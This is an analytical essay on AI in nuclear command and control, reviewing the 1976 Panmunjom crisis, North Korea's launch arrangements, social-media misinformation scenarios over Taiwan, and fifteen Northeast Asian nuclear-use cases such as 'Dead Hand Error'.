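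False alarms are the other difficulty. In the example above, a machine that fired after two fully independent alarms would be wrong about one time in eleven. A real system would presumably require more evidence, but its designers would have to prove that the sources were independent, and they could not test the system against a real attack.

In *Enhancing Decision-Making*, an episode of the NucleCast podcast, McGiffin and the host again call for AI-enabled NC3 with a dead hand, and say that AI tools would make decisions faster and better.

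### What has changed since 2019

The first practical follow-up to the workshop was CATALINK, a proposed crisis hotline that had little to do with AI. It would use a simple handheld device and its own resilient network. The Nautilus Institute proposed it in *Last Chance* (2020), written with the Stanley Center and Technology for Global Security. The Institute for Security and Technology still runs the project.

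The Institute for Security and Technology's work on AI developed separately. In 2023 Wehsener, Reiner and two co-authors published *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, on the risks to strategic stability and the steps rivals could take to reassure each other. The 2025 primer by Saltini and colleagues followed. The Institute now has a standing project on how advanced AI "will be integrated" into NC3, wording that implies integration will happen.

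Some of the 2019 judgements are out of date. Machine learning has since been tested in general use, though not in a nuclear attack. Participants expected AI to need some human involvement for the foreseeable future, but AI systems can now carry out long technical tasks with little supervision. Keeping a person in the launch decision is therefore now more a matter of policy than of technical necessity. The contrast between an eager China and a cautious America also looks weaker since General Cotton told the Senate in 2025 that his command would use AI. Leveson's remark that people mostly use AI because it is "sexy" no longer holds, because AI now does so much useful work.

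Her demand for assurance has lasted better. Developers still can't show how a large model will behave in conditions they haven't tested, and nuclear war is an extreme case. Kania's question about China also remains unanswered because Beijing discloses so little.

A meeting like this one can show how a system might fail and where specialists disagree, but not how often failures happen. Participants with security clearances could not share what they knew, and the others had to be modest in their claims. Some said outsiders would be shocked at how little capacity existed to model failures in current NC3 systems. Hayes and colleagues also suspected that the known near misses were only a fraction of the total, with others still hidden in the archives of nuclear-armed states.

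## Historical cases and war scenarios from Northeast Asia

### The August 1976 crisis in Korea

The Nautilus Institute used US freedom-of-information law to obtain papers on a 1976 crisis in Korea. On 18 August, North Korean soldiers killed two American soldiers who were trying to trim a poplar tree at Panmunjom, in the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ) between the two Koreas. Three days later, the US commander in Korea, General Richard Stilwell, sent a large force to cut the tree down. In *The August 1976 Incident Revisited*, Hayes (2018) argues that this operation brought the United States and North Korea close to nuclear war.

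Hayes's main source is *Murder at Panmunjom* (DeLateur 1987), a study by a former Marine colonel. It records that Washington sent a fighter squadron from Okinawa, prepared to use B-52 bombers from Guam and an aircraft carrier from Japan, and raised the alert level of its forces in Korea. According to Hayes, US forces also moved tactical nuclear weapons forward.

A field commander under Stilwell had advance authority to shell a North Korean barracks if its soldiers interfered with the tree cutting. Hayes thinks shelling the barracks would probably have restarted the Korean War, with nuclear artillery shells in the war zone. North Korea might have captured the nuclear shells, or the Americans might have fired them early.

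Washington might have struggled to intervene because Stilwell had tied up the secure telephone lines into South Korea. He didn't want officials in Washington or Hawaii giving orders directly to soldiers in the field, so he left the lines open with a Styrofoam cup over the receiver. Hayes says the White House could listen but not speak, while DeLateur says the lines ran to the Pentagon and to the Pacific command in Hawaii.

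South Korean special forces departed from the American plan that day by smashing up North Korean guard posts. North Korean fire also hit a US general's helicopter twice, but neither incident led to shelling.

Hayes counts the crisis as a near miss because nuclear weapons were directly involved in the military operation, which is a loose test. The advance authority covered artillery fire on one barracks, and Hayes doesn't claim that Stilwell could order nuclear fire himself. He also says that Stilwell would have had time to consult Washington before a clash became a full-scale war. The evidence better supports calling the crisis a near war with nuclear weapons close by than a case of near nuclear use. The classification affects Hayes's estimate of about one near miss every four years, because the 1976 crisis is one of three Asian cases that he added to an existing list of nine.

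According to an article by the Federation of American Scientists, the Pentagon drew the opposite lesson and concluded that the nuclear threat must have worked, because the North Koreans didn't interfere with the tree again. But the North Koreans were also facing a large conventional force, and only their records could show which threat mattered to them.

Nothing in these accounts involves automation. Better communications wouldn't have helped much either, because the general blocked lines that worked.

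Hayes thinks a similar crisis would now be harder to control. Missiles on both sides of the DMZ have cut the time for escalation from days and hours to minutes and seconds. In 1976 only one American journalist came close to discovering the operation beforehand, whereas today people would post pictures of the troops as they moved. In 2018 he also saw some improvements. The US no longer kept nuclear weapons in Korea, and he expected neither China nor Russia to back a war that North Korea started. His expectation about Russia now looks doubtful, since Russia and North Korea signed a mutual defence treaty in 2024.

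### North Korea's command system

On paper, only Kim Jong Un can give the final order for a North Korean nuclear strike, under a 2013 law cited in *DPRK's NC3 System* (Cheon 2019), a paper for the Stanford workshop. Cheon, a South Korean army officer at a defence research institute in Seoul, thinks that Kim doesn't fully trust his commanders and that the ruling party therefore stores the warheads apart from the missiles.

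Cheon describes how a launch would probably work. Kim would order a special unit to collect warheads from the party's store, drive them to the missile units and mount them. He would then send a second order, probably by underground fibre-optic cable, with a code to activate the warheads.

This arrangement gives Kim strong negative control in peacetime but weak positive control under attack. The convoy could have an accident or drive into an ambush. Electronic warfare could cut Kim off from the missile units, or an early strike could kill him. Jackson (2024), in *What Should Be Done?*, notes that South Korea, with American help, has been building precision missiles for this kind of strike on the leadership.

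North Korea also has no long-range early warning. Kim might therefore learn of an attack only when it began, which gives him a reason to fire early or to let others fire if he dies. Cheon found no provision for delegation in the 2013 law, although he thought a contingency plan likely. In September 2022 North Korea replaced that law with one ordering a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system. It is unclear from the text whether a machine or an officer with standing orders would carry this out. Either way, a strike to disarm North Korea by killing Kim could trigger a nuclear attack.

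Hayes's 2021 paper mentions automated links to launchers, but the evidence for them is thin. Hayes relies on Cheon, who relies on a news report of North Korea's own claim to have automated its missile launches. Former North Korean officers said they had never trained with an automated command system and that lower units mostly used the telephone. Their experience was of conventional forces, so the two accounts could both be true. Cheon says he couldn't tell whether North Korea had finished building a nuclear command system.

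Detection is difficult for South Korea too. North Korea tested a ballistic missile, rockets and an artillery shell on the same day in June 2026, and South Korea's military was unusually late in reporting the missile. The Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, July 7, 2026* (2026) suggests that the North may be learning to confuse launch detection.

### Six command systems in one region

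Hayes's 2021 paper compares North Korea with five other nuclear-armed states in the Asia-Pacific. Much of its material comes from the Stanford papers, and its account of who decides comes from the historian Alex Wellerstein.

| State | Who can order a strike | Early warning, as Hayes describes it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The president alone | Infrared satellites, checked by radars |
| Russia | At least two of three senior officials | New radars and satellites, still prone to error |
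| China | The heads of two committees, both of them Xi Jinping | Three large radars and no warning satellites |
| North Korea | Kim Jong Un alone | No long-range sensors |
| India | Probably the prime minister | A few radars, with very short warning of Pakistani missiles |
| Pakistan | Probably the prime minister | Short-range air-defence radars |

Hayes counts six pairs of these states that threaten each other. China belongs to three of them, so it could face nuclear crises over Korea and with India at the same time. China's communications carry both nuclear and conventional orders, which makes it hard for an outsider to tell what an intercepted order means.

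The evidence is weakest for South Asia. Hayes found almost no public data on India's network, and his best description of Pakistan's network is from 2007. Even the entry on China rests partly on a 2019 judgement that warning satellites were about ten years away.

### A false rumour over Taiwan

For countries with poor sensors, the first sign of an attack might come from social media. In October 2018 the Nautilus Institute and its partners brought together specialists in nuclear weapons and social media to consider this problem. In September 2017, for example, a fake message had told American non-combatants to leave South Korea, and US forces there had to deny it.

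The organisers assumed that no commander would launch because of a social media post alone, but that posts might sway a commander's judgement when other data were unclear. Unclear data are common. American warning staff handled 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, almost three a week. By 2018 US Strategic Command was showing Twitter feeds on the same screens as missile tracks.

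Participants first heard about online campaigns in other fields. In one study of antisemitic abuse of journalists, ten people had received 83% of the messages, which suggests that a campaign could also single out a few officers. Small groups then each took a crisis set in 2021, added surprises, and devised a "circuit breaker" to stop it. The scenario about Taiwan has the most to say about AI:

1. Taiwan declares independence and China blockades it. After an American torpedo drone sinks a Chinese submarine, China threatens to use nuclear weapons.
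2. A rumour spreads from Hong Kong that the US has put nuclear weapons back in Taiwan and that China is about to attack them with its own. Thousands of people flee the Chinese coast.
3. American analysts tell Strategic Command that the rumour may be partly true. They have intercepted orders to Chinese missile units but can't tell whether the missiles are nuclear.
4. Guided partly by AI analysis of those units, American bombers fly within range of them. Chinese commanders fear that AI has made a disarming American strike realistic, and they press to strike first.
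5. A US satellite reports two missiles heading for Okinawa and Guam. Radar hasn't confirmed them, and nobody in China has posted about seeing a launch.
6. The president begins choosing nuclear targets, and the story stops as he picks up the telephone.

The AI in this scenario creates danger without making a mistake, because Chinese commanders believe it works. Hayes has the same worry about new technology in general. The missing posts in step 5 could mean that the satellite was wrong or only that Chinese censors were quick, so the CIA can't use them to determine whether the satellite was right.

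The group suggested a circuit breaker in which China would shut down hostile social media at home and send word through trusted people that the missiles were conventional and would land in the sea. One possible route was from Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, to Jeff Bezos of Amazon. This approach depends heavily on luck and personal contacts, and an American president might not believe the message.

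Other groups had more practical ideas. One wanted social media companies to slow all traffic in a crisis while letting through messages from approved scientists and officials. The companies would need to agree to this beforehand. They would also need to know whom to call in government, and one practitioner at the workshop did not know.

Another group proposed an international body whose only job would be to collect and check information and send the same findings to every nuclear power. If seismic sensors detected something and three people reported a trail in the sky, the body would investigate. It would treat posts with no physical evidence as unconfirmed, however many there were. This remedy best fits the problem in the story, though rivals would have to trust the body before the crisis began.

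### What generated images and video change

The participants warned in 2018 that human reviewers might not be enough once deepfakes became common. Anyone can now produce convincing text, images and video cheaply. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, a faked video showed a Pakistani military spokesman admitting the loss of two aircraft.

In the Taiwan story, the rumour could now come with AI-generated footage of missiles leaving their tunnels. Twenty videos of a launch from different angles once suggested twenty witnesses, but one person with a video generator can now make all of them, so an analyst could not assume they were independent evidence.

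That strengthens the case for the information body's rule requiring physical evidence. It also weakens the hope expressed at the workshop that crowds with smartphones could serve as an independent check, unless the body could verify where and when each recording was made.

### Fifteen ways a nuclear war might start

The study with APLN and Nagasaki University's RECNA was more systematic. Von Hippel was the main author of its first report, *Possible Nuclear Use Cases in Northeast Asia* (2022), and Hayes sat on the steering committee. About thirty experts suggested cases at an online meeting in July 2021, and some wrote background papers. The project's staff then developed fifteen cases, several with variants, and experts reviewed them that October.

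Each case had to be plausible, take place between 2025 and 2030, and have some link to Korea. To judge plausibility, the staff asked whether the actors had the means to do what the story required, whether something similar had happened before, and whether a believable path led there from 2021. The social media scenarios were much looser by that standard. The Korean one, for example, includes a heatwave that kills 100 million people.

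In the first variant of a case called "We're Still Here", North Korea wants attention. Sanctions and food shortages are hurting it, and a disputed election or another crisis has distracted Washington. In late winter, when the wind usually blows south, North Korea fires a small nuclear weapon at a thinly populated South Korean island or coastal village. It expects the limited damage to show that its aim is to force negotiations.

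The Americans take the explosion for the start of a larger attack. With their allies, they bomb North Korean artillery near the DMZ, and they use one or more nuclear weapons on buried missile sites. They spare Kim and avoid the cities. An American delegation assures China that the US doesn't intend to take over the North, and China keeps its troops on its own side of the border. The shock brings everyone to negotiations, and North Korea admits inspectors in return for aid. By about 2045, the two Korean economies have largely merged.

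Von Hippel calls this variant optimistic. It depends on the US sparing the leaders while attacking the weapons they command. Von Hippel doubts that military plans would allow this, since a strike on command posts might kill the leaders anyway. If it did, he expects heavy nuclear retaliation. In a harsher variant, North Korea hits an American carrier group instead, and the war spreads to Japan and the United States.

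Only one of the fifteen cases centers on automated launch. In "Dead Hand Error", a solar storm knocks out some Russian radars and communications when tensions are high. Russia's automated system mistakes a South Korean space launch for an attack and fires nuclear weapons at several American bases in South Korea. Frantic diplomacy and Russian concessions persuade the US not to retaliate. The scenario's stated lesson is to use "extreme caution" with AI in launch systems.

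The initial mistake has a precedent. In 1995, Russian officers briefly mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible attack. The automatic response is harder to believe, because the machine in the story fires before any warhead has landed, whereas Russia's real one is reportedly a last resort. The case illustrates what could happen if Russia allowed the machine to act on warning alone.

Cyberattacks also play a small part, mainly in a variant where hackers launch a missile from China, Russia or the United States. But failures of command and communication appear throughout. In many cases one side misreads the other or can't reach it in time. Von Hippel recommends reliable hotlines, backup controls and clear orders for commanders who lose contact.

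One reason AI plays a small role is that the project chose the years 2025 to 2030, partly to avoid technologies that weren't yet on the horizon in 2021. AI has advanced so quickly since then that its small role now looks like a significant gap.

### From stories to policy

In its second year, the project modelled the effects of five cases. The calculations needed a place, a season, a time of day, the size of each weapon and the height of the explosion, because these determine who is exposed and where fallout travels. The original plan left out the effects of escalation beyond the region, so casualty figures from such a model depend on the war spreading no further than the scenario describes.

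Jackson, who wrote the third-year report on policy, distinguishes structural risk, such as an imbalance of forces that rewards striking first, from situational risk, which rises when governments use military moves to make threats. He thinks both are high in parts of Northeast Asia. The 1976 operation was a clear example of situational risk, and the Pentagon's belief that it worked helps explain why governments keep making such threats.

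Jackson limits his recommendations to China, Japan, the two Koreas and the United States because the war in Ukraine had complicated dealings with Russia. That is understandable, but it puts "Dead Hand Error", the one case about automated launch, outside the report's scope.

Neither Jackson nor von Hippel gives probabilities, and Jackson says even experts can't assign reliable ones to nuclear war. A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose each of fifteen independent paths to war has six steps, and each step has an even chance of following the one before. Each path then has a 1 in 64 chance of leading to war, but the chance that at least one does is about 21%. If each step had a 30% chance instead, the chance of war would fall to about 1%, and nobody knows the real figures well enough to choose between these answers.

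Von Hippel uses stories anyway because he thinks planners tend to overlook events that haven't happened before. A wide range of cases also lets planners look for measures that would help in many of them, such as a hotline that works during a solar storm. These are good reasons to write scenarios, but the number of cases of each kind doesn't show how likely that kind is. Ten of the fifteen begin with a first strike by North Korea or by the US and South Korea, largely because the project set out to study Korea.

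The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* applies the same approach more directly to AI. In its scenario exercise, participants considered four possible worlds, including an AI arms race and one in which humans keep control, and asked how AI would affect warning, targeting and decision support in each. These scenarios are also hypothetical, but they compare different uses of AI, which the Northeast Asia study wasn't designed to do.
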